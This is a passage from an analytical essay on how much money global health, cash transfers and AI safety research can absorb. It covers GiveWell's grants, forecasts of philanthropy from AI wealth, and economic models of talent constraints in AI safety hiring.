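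Within the 2025 total, funding for GiveWell's four top charities fell from $302 million to $125 million, while funding for other programs rose from $95 million to $303 million. GiveWell attributes the drop to the top charities' particular needs that year, rather than to their having run out of room for more funding. Annual totals are also uneven because GiveWell counts a multi-year grant in the year it commits the money. The 2026 grant to the Against Malaria Foundation was more than twice what all four top charities received in 2025, but it did not fill the foundation's needs. The EA Forum post *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* points out that the grant covers three years in a single country.

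GiveWell raised its forecast for 2026 grants quickly. In February it planned to grant at least $500 million, and by July it thought the total might reach about $1 billion. In the autumn it expected to pass $1 billion, according to its *Looking Ahead to the Next Generation of Malaria Tools* (2026).

In July GiveWell estimated that lowering its bar from 8x to 6x might add around $90 million to its grants in 2026. If the year's total is $1 billion, the lower bar accounts for about 15% of the increase over 2025. Most of that increase apparently did not require accepting weaker programs, although this conclusion relies on GiveWell's own estimates of what each program is worth.

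On November 30, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid 2026) announced that Coefficient Giving would provide $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. Four months earlier, Coefficient Giving had described its $1 billion for 2026 as a one-off surge. Its commitments for 2026 through 2028 now total $4.5 billion.

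GiveWell has not yet shown that it can spend at this rate. In 2025 it directed about $167 million to malaria programs, 39% of the money it directed that year. If it spreads the $2 billion evenly over two years, it will have to direct $1 billion a year to malaria, about six times as much as in 2025.

### The search for good grants

Health giving is also short of skilled people, because someone has to find and check each grant. GiveWell's research team had roughly doubled to 79 people by July and reached 85 by September 2026 (GiveWell, 2026). GiveWell lists this growth first among the reasons for its larger grants. If it grants $1 billion this year, each researcher will account for about $12 million. Muehlhauser expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in their first year. The jobs differ too much for a close comparison, but GiveWell clearly needs many researchers to spend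 a large budget in its usual way.

In 2023, missing information kept GiveWell from funding most of a $50 million to $100 million gap in the Congo's net campaigns. GiveWell had considered paying for a large part of the gap, but it didn't know enough about basic matters, such as what proportion of the nets reached households, and it made a smaller grant because a decision was urgent. Three years later, having studied a past grant in detail, analyzed the new survey and interviewed people involved in the campaigns, it made a grant several times the size of the original gap. Better research explains only part of the difference, because the new grant also covers more provinces and more campaigns.

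Small grants can take a lot of staff time. In 2025, after cuts in US foreign aid, GiveWell spent about six weeks investigating a $1.9 million grant to keep health care and malnutrition treatment going in northern Cameroon. It used several simple models instead of its usual detailed one. GiveWell made 128 grants in its 2025 reporting year, or about one for every $3.3 million it directed. At that average, it would need about 750 grants to direct $2.5 billion.

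GiveWell's *January 2026 updates* (2026) acknowledges that GiveWell used to rely mainly on referrals, existing partners and occasional unsolicited approaches, so it could miss capable organizations. It has since invited proposals to widen its search. For vaccination, it assessed more than 100 proposals and funded 11 additional programs, six of them in the Congo. It plans to run several programs side by side and compare the results.

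Funders can also move more money by working through institutions that already operate in many countries. GiveWell has formed a partnership with the Global Fund that will begin with $55 million for malaria prevention and treatment in African countries (Global Fund, 2026). GiveWell has also committed up to $214 million for malaria vaccines to Gavi, which finances vaccination in poorer countries (Gavi, 2026). Because of budget constraints, Gavi had planned to support only 70% of eligible children in areas with moderate or high transmission. Addeh reports that the grant could restore that share to 85% if Gavi's board approves it in December. Twenty-five African countries already give the vaccine through routine immunization, so Gavi can build on existing delivery systems.

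One agreement of this kind can replace more than 60 grants of average size. It may also make the effect of each dollar harder to trace, because GiveWell's money joins a much larger budget that managers and other donors can rearrange. GiveWell has little experience with such agreements. It chose the Against Malaria Foundation to deliver nets in the Congo partly because it had never made or managed a grant to the Global Fund.

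### How large the remaining gaps are

Several organizations have published estimates of how much funding the main programs could use. These estimates overlap, because the Against Malaria Foundation's nets are also part of the wider need for malaria programs, so adding them together would count some needs twice. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, describes the funding gaps at two charities in *Finishing the fight*. The Against Malaria Foundation gives its own longer-term figure in *Closing the malaria gap* (2026). GiveWell's *$3.5 Billion in New Commitments from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures* gives the broadest estimates.

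| Program | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation's nets in priority countries | About $200 million | 2026 | Giving What We Can |
| Malaria Consortium's seasonal medicine | $100–200 million | Each year | Giving What We Can |
| Against Malaria Foundation | $4–5 billion | Six years | Against Malaria Foundation |
| Malaria prevention and treatment | At least $9 billion | Six years | GiveWell |
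| Other global health and development programs | Over $20 billion | Six years | GiveWell |

The foundation's long-term figure is about $670 million to $830 million a year, over three times its shortfall for 2026. The shortfall covers campaigns that countries have already planned, while the six-year estimate can include campaigns they would plan only if they expected the money. The foundation has raised about $1.14 billion to date, and the estimate implies spending roughly four times that in six years. Factories can probably make more nets with notice, but national malaria programs and distributors would also have to expand.

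GiveWell has been more cautious about its own plans than about the size of the gap. In the autumn it aimed to grant at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 through 2032, and possibly several times as much. It said the total would depend on how much money was available, whether good programs could expand, whether countries wanted them, and how they compared with other uses of the money. The new $2 billion commitment makes more money available but doesn't change the other three conditions. GiveWell still wants to raise at least $7 billion more in the near term.

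These totals are estimates of room for more funding only if every dollar in them meets a stated cost-effectiveness bar. For example, if GiveWell's $9 billion includes opportunities as low as its current bar of 6x, the last dollar would do a little over a third as much good as the average dollar in the Congolese grant. A donor with an 8x bar would have to exclude some of the total.

An organization that raises money for health programs also has an incentive to find large funding gaps. GiveWell has some credibility here because in 2021 it told donors that it expected more money than it could spend well. In July 2026 it promised to tell them if it reaches "a funding level where we think there are more effective options". That warning would be useful to someone choosing among health programs, but GiveWell's ratings compare ways of improving health and raising incomes and don't cover AI safety.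 Even if GiveWell keeps its promise, AI safety could become the better choice without GiveWell telling donors.

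## Global health with tens of billions more a year

GiveWell's estimates of the remaining funding gaps total about $5 billion a year, and it expects to direct about $1 billion in 2026. Wealth from AI companies could bring in perhaps ten or even fifty times what GiveWell directs now. Donors would then have to look beyond GiveWell's current list, and the value of each additional dollar would depend on what else they found.

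### How much money might arrive

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known forecast in May 2026. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, she estimated that AI wealth would soon add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in "intended" giving. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion when investors valued the company at $850 billion. She put the pledges of Anthropic's founders at $90 billion and its employees' charitable accounts at $60 billion, using a valuation of $900 billion. (Anthropic has since listed at about $1.5 trillion.) These three pools total $370 billion, and the lower figure assumes that donors give away 10% of that each year. The upper figure assumes that both companies double in value and that donors give 15% a year, which comes to $111 billion before Ransohoff rounds it down.

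The weakest assumption is the rate of giving. Ransohoff considers 10% cautious because foundations pay out 5% to 9% of their assets a year on average, and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. But much of this wealth is not yet in either. Nick Allardice, who runs GiveDirectly, notes in *The Absorption Problem* (2026) that the very rich usually give about 1.2% of their assets a year, though he expects these donors to give a larger share. Vota (2026), in *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?*, uses the 5% minimum payout that US tax law sets for private foundations and estimates about $17 billion a year. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, also doubts the forecast, citing the record of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth.

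Global health would get only part of the money. Ransohoff expects the new donors to focus first on AI risks and biosecurity. In a post on vaccines, the Center for Global Development (CGD), a research organization, "optimistically" assumes that 33% will go to global development, which includes schooling and incomes as well as health. The table applies a one-third share to several rates of giving.

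| Assets and yearly rate of giving | Total per year | One third, for global development |
|---|---|---|
| $370 billion at 1.2% | $4.4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $370 billion at 5% | $18.5 billion | $6 billion |
| $370 billion at 10% | $37 billion | $12 billion |
| $740 billion at 15% | $111 billion | $37 billion |

Development receives tens of billions a year only in the last row, so ten times GiveWell's present scale is a more realistic case to plan for than fifty times.

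### The case that $50 billion is spendable

CGD took up Ransohoff's forecast in a series of posts called *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026). The views in the posts are their authors' own, since CGD takes no institutional positions. In the first post, *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively*, Rachel Glennerster and Leah Rosenzweig point out that the US government disbursed about $50 billion in foreign aid in 2025, down from an average of $75 billion a year between 2022 and 2024. India alone spends about $210 billion a year on social protection.

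These comparisons show that institutions can absorb such sums, but they are weak evidence of room for more funding, because neither the US government nor India's has to meet a bar like GiveWell's. Glennerster and Rosenzweig would address this by earmarking gifts for the best programs of very large organizations, such as BRAC, which runs anti-poverty programs, and the International Rescue Committee, which works in crises. (They disclose that they have worked closely with both.) They also suggest World Bank trust funds, which hold donors' money for a stated purpose. Disbursements from these funds rose by 42% in 2025, to $26.6 billion. An institution of that size can evidently expand quickly, but the increase doesn't show what the extra money achieved.

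Someone would still have to choose the programs. CGD cites Ransohoff's view that advisers such as GiveWell and Coefficient Giving might need to grow five- or tenfold. CGD proposes sharing the work with research groups that already judge evidence, such as the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab. These groups would run competitions for large organizations to bid on multiyear contracts.

The main health proposals in the series come with prices.

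| Proposal | Cost | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care at birth in 55 countries | $2.9–3.2 billion a year | A life saved for about $1,500 |
| Partnerships with national health systems | $2.55 billion a year | A year of healthy life for about $200 |
| Filling Gavi's gaps and speeding up malaria vaccination | About $1 billion a year | 800,000 more children saved by 2030, from malaria vaccination alone |
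| Small payments to parents for vaccine visits in three countries | Up to $600 million a year | Fewer children who miss later doses |
| Treatment of severe wasting | $450 million a year | 10 million children treated each year |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | $10–12 billion once | Varies; donors pay only for success |

The yearly items add up to a little under $8 billion. To spend $50 billion, donors would have to add research, one-time projects, schools and a lot of cash or similar help for very poor households. CGD's sample allocation reaches $50 billion, but CGD notes that several of the amounts are one-time or spread over years, so the allocation doesn't show that the field could use $50 billion every year.

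### Checking the proposals

Emergency care at birth looks like the most cost-effective program in the table. CGD's *Protect Women and Newborns*, by Akhil Bansal, describes a package of skills, medicines and equipment for common dangers such as heavy bleeding or a baby who does not start breathing. The $3 billion in funding would raise coverage from 68% to 90% of births and, at $1,500 per life, save two million lives a year. That is over 40% of all the maternal deaths, newborn deaths and stillbirths that Bansal counts worldwide, which seems too many for a 22-point rise in coverage. Elsewhere in the post, Bansal writes of saving "hundreds of thousands" of lives by expanding proven programs. If the package saved 500,000 lives, the cost per life would be $6,000, and the deaths averted would not quite justify a grant at GiveWell's 6x bar. The program could still be excellent, but its average cost-effectiveness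 at full scale is much less certain than the $1,500 figure suggests.

The vaccine figures also vary within the series. Glennerster and Rosenzweig think Gavi could absorb $4–5 billion by 2030 to expand malaria vaccination. CGD's vaccine post puts the malaria part of the yearly need at $460 million, or about $2 billion over the same period. If saving the 800,000 children requires the larger sum, each life costs $5,000 to $6,250, close to GiveWell's bar.

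New vaccines could absorb more money later. CGD estimates that bringing a vaccine through early clinical testing costs $319–469 million, including the cost of failures. Giving a new vaccine to the 72 million children whom Gavi helps to immunize would cost about $1.4 billion at $20 per child. CGD lists 13 priority diseases, so a successful research program would create new funding needs for years. But some of the money would produce no vaccine, as has been the case with 40 years of HIV research.

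Governments' own health spending limits how much money the country partnerships can absorb. CGD's *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions* proposes giving $2.5 billion a year directly to the health budgets of six to ten poor countries. Another $50 million would help about 30 governments decide which treatments to pay for. No government could receive more than half of what it already spends on health, so that donors' money would grow only as the government's own spending grew. All low-income governments together spend about $12 billion a year on health, so the plan could absorb at most $6 billion even if all of them qualified. To take $2.5 billion, the chosen partners would need to account for over 40% of that spending.

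The estimate of $200 per year of healthy life comes from a CGD-funded study by Jessica Ochalek that no journal has yet reviewed. It is the median for low-income countries at current spending, and individual countries range from $78 to $695. CGD claims that $2.5 billion would buy 12.5 million healthy years after some allowance for diminishing returns. But $2.5 billion divided by $200 is exactly 12.5 million, so either there is no allowance or it relies on choosing countries where a healthy year costs less than the median. The post's author, who has long managed a program of the kind the post recommends, concedes that bed nets buy more health per dollar. The argument for partnerships is that stronger health systems last after donors leave.

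Prizes and purchase commitments can absorb billions, but most of the money on CGD's new list would go outside ordinary global health. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy or subsidize a product that does not exist yet. Governments and the Gates Foundation made the first one in 2009, promising $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines. By 2020 those vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. On CGD's list, $8–10 billion is for pandemic antivirals and a universal COVID-19 vaccine, and another $1.7 billion is for reducing American drug costs and methane from livestock. The global health items are a test for newborn sepsis ($60 million), sensors for unsafe water ($12 million) and prizes of $30–50 million for new uses of existing drugs. Unless donors funded many of these prizes, global health would receive about 1% of the total.

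### Cash as the fallback

Once a donor runs out of health programs above the bar, the obvious alternative is to give poor people money. GiveDirectly's main program makes a one-time payment of about $1,000 to each household in very poor villages in Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique, Rwanda and Uganda. GiveWell now rates it at 3x to 4x, so a donor who moves from work at 6x to cash loses a third to a half of the value of each dollar. This makes very large health budgets look much better than they did a few years ago, when GiveWell put cash at 1x and the same move would have lost five sixths of the value.

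The estimate could change again. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) puts the figure for Rwanda at 3.3x, with a middle range of 2.0x to 4.1x. About half of the benefit is what recipients gain by spending more. Another third goes to people in nearby villages, because recipients buy from local shops and farmers, who then have more to spend. GiveWell based its estimate of this benefit to neighbors mainly on a large trial in Kenya, but discounted the result heavily because it was surprisingly high and may not hold elsewhere. If GiveWell took the trial at face value, cash would rate 4x to 6x, and some of it would reach the current bar. With no benefit to neighbors, the Rwandan figure would drop to about 2.2x.

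There are enough poor people to absorb cash transfers for a long time. By GiveWell's figures for Rwanda, $1 million reaches about 3,300 people. At that rate, reaching each of the roughly 847 million people who live on less than $3 a day once would cost about $255 billion, or five years of giving at $50 billion a year. GiveDirectly's large payments have reached at most about 400,000 of the 18.6 million poorest households in its five countries. Paying the rest would cost about $24 billion.

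After that, a donor could pay the same households again, but GiveWell assumes an extra dollar matters less to people who are better off. For the same reason, it rates cash at about 4x in Malawi but 3x in Kenya, where recipients are less poor.

### What limits cash

An organization has to deliver the payments, and GiveDirectly spent only about $100 million on its international programs in 2024. According to CGD, GiveDirectly claims it could deliver $1.4 billion within a few years. But CGD's *How to Spend Your AI Philanthropy on Education* reports that GiveDirectly thinks it could only double its spending in a year, or perhaps reach ten times its present size with hard work. If its annual spending doubled every year from 2024, it would first pass $10 billion in 2031. GiveDirectly's public goal is only to deliver $5 billion by 2035.

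When COVID-19 spread in 2020, GiveDirectly went from delivering $40 million a year to about $250 million. Allardice writes that the money reached hundreds of thousands of families, but that many staff burned out and the organization took risks he would not take again. He thinks that in several places it avoided disaster only by luck.

GiveDirectly pays through mobile money, a service that lets people hold and send money by text message, so recipients need a mobile phone, a network signal and usually an identity document. About 70% of people have mobile phones and more than two billion use mobile money, according to GiveDirectly's *When crisis hits, emergency cash could arrive in days, not months* (2025). Phone ownership and mobile money use are presumably lower in the poorest villages. GiveDirectly offers phones for about $15 and usually deducts the cost from the first payment. This year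 it raised money to build a supply chain for many more phones, the Associated Press reported on KSL. It has also spent months identifying the biggest obstacles to rapid growth.

People must then exchange the electronic money for cash through local agents. Uganda has about 472,000 agents, or one for every nine of its poorest households. Mozambique has 24,000, or about one for every 240, which makes it one of the hardest places to pay people. It also has more very poor households than any of GiveDirectly's other four countries.

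Staff and permissions take longer to arrange than phones. Field officers hold a meeting in each village and go door to door to check who lives there. Opening a new country takes GiveDirectly one to two years because it needs government approval, accounts with payment companies and a director whom both officials and villagers trust. GiveDirectly had neglected its relations with officials in Uganda, and rumors spread that it was buying votes. The authorities shut it down, and it took two years to recover. Allardice argues that to guard against fraud, a charity paying out $5 billion a year needs a different monitoring system from one paying out $250 million, and must build it before the money arrives.

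Large payments might also push up prices, which would offset some of the gain. GiveDirectly's *Can cash accelerate the end of extreme poverty?* (2025) reports a test in which every adult in Khongoni, Malawi, received $550. Together, the payments equaled a year's output of the local economy. Prices rose about 1% more than in surrounding areas, and the difference was gone after five months. People spent the money gradually, traders ordered more stock, and shoppers could go to the nearby city of Lilongwe if a local seller charged too much.

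The result is encouraging but comes from GiveDirectly's own report on a single area. A small area can draw goods from the rest of the country, but if every district received cash at once, the country would have to produce or import the extra goods, and prices could rise further. GiveDirectly has started a larger test in Chiradzulu, a Malawian district where it plans to reach 185,000 people by early 2027, with payments worth about 85% of local output. Researchers from Oxford and elsewhere are running a randomized trial there and recording the prices of more than 100 products monthly. GiveWell is paying for part of the data collection and plans to fund an independent replication.

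Governments could distribute more cash than any charity. The World Bank already supports large government cash programs, and a trust fund could extend them. But GiveWell's 3x rating applies to GiveDirectly's program, which chooses very poor villages, pays large sums and calls recipients to confirm that the money arrived. A government program that reaches fewer poor people, or loses more money before it reaches recipients, would be worth less.

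### What health systems can take on

Health programs require more from a country than cash transfers do. Another $12 billion a year for health in low-income countries would equal everything their governments now spend on it. That spending is only $17 per person, against an estimated $79 for a basic package of care. The need is clear, but ministries can't hire nurses who haven't trained, and clinics need steady supplies of medicine and power. For vaccines, Allardice names refrigerated transport, clinics and health workers as the main obstacles. There are also too few people to do the planning. India's agency for assessing treatments completed 30 assessments in four years for a population of 1.4 billion.

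Quality can also fall when a program moves from a charity to a government. Allardice cites a nationwide experiment in Kenya in which researchers randomly assigned the same contract-teacher program to a nonprofit or to the government. The nonprofit's version raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, a solid effect for a school program, while the government's version had no detectable effect. The economist John List has found that between 50% and 90% of programs lose a substantial part of their measured effect when they grow. Handing out nets may be easier to copy than teaching, but many plans for very large budgets depend on the step the Kenyan trial tested, which is handing a proven program to a ministry.

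Donors can also overload a health system by paying for only one disease, since this may pull staff and attention away from others. In a thought experiment, CGD compares two clinics in a low-income country. With $1,000, the clinic that offers the four best treatments for any disease saves 117 years of healthy life, and the one that offers the four best HIV treatments saves 52. The example shows how an earmark can cut the value of health money by more than half.

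Services that rely on donors can collapse when the donors leave. Aid for maternal and child health in the worst-affected countries fell from $1.66 billion to about $850 million in 2025, according to an estimate from the nonprofit PATH, quoted by Bansal. The World Health Organization's director for Africa expected disruptions of up to 60% to services such as vaccination and maternal care in some countries, according to Devex's *Can we all get on the same page with AI?*. New donors whose wealth depends on AI share prices could cause the same damage if they hired thousands of health workers and then withdrew.

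The cuts have also left some capacity unused. Jhpiego, which has trained birth attendants in more than a dozen countries, lost most of its US funding. The International Rescue Committee can now treat only 600,000 of the 20 million or more children with severe wasting in the countries where it does this work. It estimates it could reach 10 million a year within five years, with the cost per child falling from $67 to $44. Rehiring trained teams should be faster than building new ones, so the first few billion dollars may be easier to spend well than the next few. This advantage will shrink as former staff find other work.

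### A deep pool or a narrow channel

Glennerster and Rosenzweig, writing for CGD, think global health and development can absorb a lot more money, because existing institutions already handle tens of billions, many proven programs reach only a fraction of the people who need them, and cash transfers can absorb the rest at a moderately lower value. Allardice, who runs the organization best placed to deliver those transfers, thinks planners underestimate how long good programs take to grow. All three have an interest in the question. Glennerster and Rosenzweig recommend organizations and projects they work with, and Allardice would benefit if donors paid for charities to prepare.

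The disagreement matters more when the budget is larger. Suppose that $8 billion a year of health work is worth 6x and that everything beyond it goes to cash or similar programs. If those programs keep their current value of about 3.5x, a $10 billion budget averages 5.5x and a $50 billion budget averages 3.9x. If rapid growth halves their value, the averages fall to about 5.2x and 2.4x. At ten times GiveWell's present scale, the two views differ little on the average but by a factor of two on the next dollar, which is worth 3.5x on one view and 1.75x on the other.

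The evidence supports the claim that global health has enough good funding opportunities for a budget of several billion dollars a year that grows over time. It does not support a jump to $50 billion within a year or two, since no organization has shown that it can expand cash transfers or health care that quickly and remain as cost-effective as GiveWell estimates. A donor with that much money could commit it now and release it as programs grew. On a podcast from the software company Dimagi, Allardice argued that the biggest risk is that donors hold back their money because they see no credible place to put it.

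## What it means for a field to be talent-constrained

A health or cash program that grows too fast can run short of nurses, refrigerated transport or mobile money agents. Many people in AI safety call their field talent-constrained, meaning that it is short of people who can do the work well, and they say such people are harder to replace than those resources. The term compares people with money, so whether it applies depends on how much money the field has as well as how many good people.

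### The definition

A field is talent-constrained if, at its current spending, one more suitable person would add much more than the field's best alternative use of the money needed to employ them. That money covers their pay and anything else the employer must provide, such as a desk and a laptop.

Suppose a research organization spends $200,000 a year on each researcher. If its director would give up $1 million of other spending to gain one more researcher as good as its current staff, a new researcher is worth five times their cost, and the organization is talent-constrained. If the director would give up only $200,000, people and money are in balance. If three good researchers are ready to start and the director can't pay them, the organization is funding-constrained, and finding a fourth would not help.

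Money still has some value to a talent-constrained organization. In the first case, another $200,000 does a fifth as much good as another researcher, perhaps by buying computing time or hiring an assistant to take over paperwork. If the work is important enough, that may still be a lot of good.

Unfilled vacancies are weak evidence of a talent constraint, because any organization with staff turnover has some. If an organization has 25 posts, people stay for three years on average and each replacement takes four months to find, two or three posts will usually be empty, even if good candidates are plentiful. A talent-constrained field can also have no vacancies, because nobody advertises jobs at organizations that do not exist yet. Muehlhauser's list of needed AI safety projects includes organizations that still lack a founder.

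The number of applicants is also a poor guide to whether a field is talent-constrained, because a thousand applicants may include fifty suitable people or none. A person is suitable if they could do the job about as well as current staff, without taking up more of their colleagues' time than the work is worth.

### How money and people combine

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that gives output for each combination of inputs. Let M be the money a field spends on everything except its people, and L the number of suitable people. One common type of formula is

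output = M^0.3 × L^0.7.

The exponents are invented, but they reflect a field in which people matter more than equipment. If M doubles and L stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 1.23.

The other extreme is fixed proportions, where each person needs a set amount of money and can't use any more. If every researcher needs exactly $100,000 of computing time, 100 researchers can use $10 million. The table starts with that balance of researchers and money.

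| Change | Output with M^0.3 × L^0.7 | Output with fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the money | Up 23% | No change |
| Twice the people | Up 62% | No change |
| Twice the money and twice the people | Up 100% | Up 100% |

Under either formula, money and people are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. Under the first, money can also partly replace people, but poorly, since the field would need ten times as much money to double its output without adding people. Under fixed proportions, no amount of money alone would double output.

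The first formula also shows why the same group of people can be talent-constrained one year and not the next. If an organization has 100 researchers who cost $200,000 each and spends $50 million on everything else, one more researcher raises output by about 0.7%. Getting the same increase from other spending would take another $1.2 million, so an extra researcher is worth almost six times what they cost. If the other spending fell to $8.6 million and the researchers stayed the same, an extra researcher would still raise output by 0.7%. But about $200,000 of other spending would now do the same, so the organization would no longer be talent-constrained.

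A surge of donations therefore makes a field more talent-constrained unless the number of suitable people grows with it. How much this matters depends on how long the field has to adjust. Within a few months, an organization can do little with extra money except spend it on the people it has, so it needs money and people in nearly fixed proportions. Over ten years, it can train people, raise pay and attract staff from other fields, so extra money is more likely to increase the number of suitable people.

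### A thousand applicants and an empty post

Suppose an AI safety organization with two years' budget in the bank advertises for a researcher and receives 1,000 applications. Six months later the post is still open, and the director says the field is talent-constrained. The rejected applicants have good reason to doubt this, but several things could explain the vacancy.

The job may require judgment that few applicants have had time to develop. A senior researcher has to choose questions worth studying, notice when a project is failing and supervise other people. If most applicants are beginners who each need four hours a week of a senior colleague's time, hiring ten would take up that colleague's whole working week. The organization could easily afford them, but it would lose a senior researcher's output in exchange for theirs. In that case the director is right about the shortage, but it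 is a shortage of experienced people.

The organization may also have failed to recognize good candidates. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 applicants could do the job well, and a written test passes 80% of them and only 5% of the rest. That leaves about 58 people, 8 of them suitable. If checking each person properly takes a senior researcher a day, checking them all takes nearly three months of working days. If the organization stops after ten, there is about a one-in-five chance that none of those ten was suitable.

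Research on scientists suggests that such mistakes are serious. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) estimates a model of researchers' productivity from a nationally representative survey. It finds that productivity is very unevenly distributed and that allocating the existing research budget more efficiently could be worth billions of dollars. Much of that gain would come from better ways of identifying talented scientists. The estimates cover the whole research workforce, so they don't show how often a small organization rejects the wrong people. But where a few researchers produce far more than the rest, rejecting one of them means losing a lot of research.

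Another explanation is that the director has set the hiring bar too high. If a researcher as good as the current staff would be worth six times their cost, one half as good would still be worth about three times their cost. A director who has unspent money and rejects that person must either think a weaker hire would do some harm or be making a mistake.

One reader who replied to the mid-2023 forum post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* argued that weaker hires can do harm, because the typical researcher, more than the best one, determines which work a field admires. (Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems do what people intend.) In the reader's example, if a government suddenly put $100 billion into alignment, people with useless projects would soon make up over 90% of the field and then decide who got the next grants. Bad work could survive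 longer in alignment than in medicine, because alignment has no equivalent of clinical trials to show whether something works.

This answered another reader, who had argued that large, inefficient fields still achieve more than small, careful ones, and that 300 perfectly coordinated people could not have matched the results of cancer research. Both points may be correct at different scales. The argument about the typical researcher is a good reason to fear thousands of weak projects, but a much weaker reason for an organization of 30 people to leave a post empty when it could hire someone slightly below its average.

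Finally, the pay may be too low. The best candidates may never apply, or may turn the job down for one at an AI company. The director could test this by advertising the post again at twice the salary. If a suitable person then accepts, the organization was short of talent only at the salary it had been offering.

These explanations call for different remedies, and money can pay for most of them, including longer trials for promising applicants and higher salaries. Money is least useful for providing the years of experience a senior researcher needs. So even if the director's statement is true, a donor can't tell from it whether a gift would help.

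### The economist's objection

In most markets a shortage corrects itself. When employers want more workers than they can find, they offer higher pay, and more people train for the job or move into it. On this view, an employer who complains of a talent shortage is simply refusing to pay the market price.

In 1959, the United States was trying to overtake the Soviet Union in space technology, and employers could not find enough engineers and physicists. Kenneth Arrow and William Capron argued that year that shortages result from rapid shifts in demand, because pay and supply take time to catch up. The delay is long in science because training takes years. Richard Freeman later showed that this delay can also produce cycles. High pay attracts many students at once, and they all graduate several years later, when employers may no longer want so many.

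An employer might also not raise pay, even for someone it values highly, because it would probably have to give its current staff the same raise. The organization in the earlier example has 100 researchers at $200,000 each, and another researcher is worth $1.2 million of other spending. If offering $300,000 attracted ten more people, the organization would spend $3 million on their salaries and $10 million on raises for its current researchers. Each extra researcher would then cost $1.3 million, slightly more than they are worth. If the offer attracted 20 people, they would cost $800,000 each and the organization should make it. So an employer can truthfully say that a good hire is worth six times the salary and still be right not to raise salaries.

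Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in American science. Most spending on research and development pays for salaries, so the result of extra spending depends on how many more people become available when pay rises. Suppose that a 1% rise in pay brings in ε% more workers. Of a small increase in total salary spending, the share that goes into higher pay is

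1/(1 + ε).

When a field gets more money for salaries, some of it raises the pay of people who would have done the work anyway. How much depends on the elasticity of labor supply, ε, which is the percentage by which the amount of work supplied rises when pay rises by 1%. The share is half if ε is 1 and 80% if ε is 0.25.

Goolsbee compared government research spending with the wages that scientists and engineers reported in the Current Population Survey, a regular survey of American households. When the government spent more, wages rose significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is often related to defense. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the paper, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defense, got no such raises. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore less likely to explain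 the result.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what government research spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. If an older estimate credited a program with 100 units of research, the true figure would be between 67 and 77. This is a serious loss, but most of the estimated effect remains. Government spending also reduces research at firms that don't receive it, because they must pay their engineers more to keep them. Similarly, an AI safety funder who pays for large raises at one organization may make it harder for other organizations to keep their staff.

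Goolsbee studied entire professions, whose size changes slowly. AI safety is a tiny field that can use higher pay to attract software engineers from much larger ones, so hiring a good engineer for an AI safety project is probably easier than his finding suggests. His finding may be more accurate for people with ten years' experience in AI safety, since no salary can increase their number this year.

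An alternative to paying more for the same scientists is to train new ones. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, criticized the American government for subsidizing the demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether universities would produce enough of them.

### What it costs to redirect a scientist

A field can also grow by persuading trained people to change subject. The best measurements of what this costs come from the economist Kyle Myers, who studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves, but for some topics the agency sets aside money and asks for proposals. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019) describes such competitions, each offering $2 million to $3 million for work on a narrow subject such as brain tumors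 in children.

Myers first asked whether winning such a grant changes what a scientist does. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the agency wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

He then estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to apply. For each competition he knew the sum on offer, how similar the topic was to each scientist's earlier work, and who entered. Scientists who enter a competition far from their usual subject show that the money is worth the trouble of changing. Myers calculated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million before making a 30% change in research direction, which is a common change in the data. The NIH's ordinary grants are much smaller.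 According to an earlier draft's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation, which Myers considered small in practice, required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

Whether scientists applied for funding depended far more on how similar their past work was to the topic than on money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity affected the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. A funder who wants work on a new subject will therefore get most of its applications from people already doing very similar work.

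The published version of the study, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), also estimated how productive the grants were. The scientists who pursued targeted grants seemed to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost of attracting them.

The $4 million figure doesn't apply directly to AI safety. It is research funding for a laboratory, not a personal bonus. Biomedical scientists also have equipment, staff and reputations tied to one subject, while a young programmer has less to give up. One reader of the 2023 forum post was "really stunned" at a London conference by how many skilled people were moving from other fields into interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. That is only an anecdote, but it suggests that some people will switch for far less than $4 million. Myers's results are more relevant to established professors, whom the field would most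 like to have as supervisors.

Myers also knew of no grant intended only to help scientists change their laboratory's focus. Funders nearly always expect research results in return. AI safety funders have been more willing to pay for the change itself, through grants that let people study for some months before they produce anything.

### When the NIH's budget doubled

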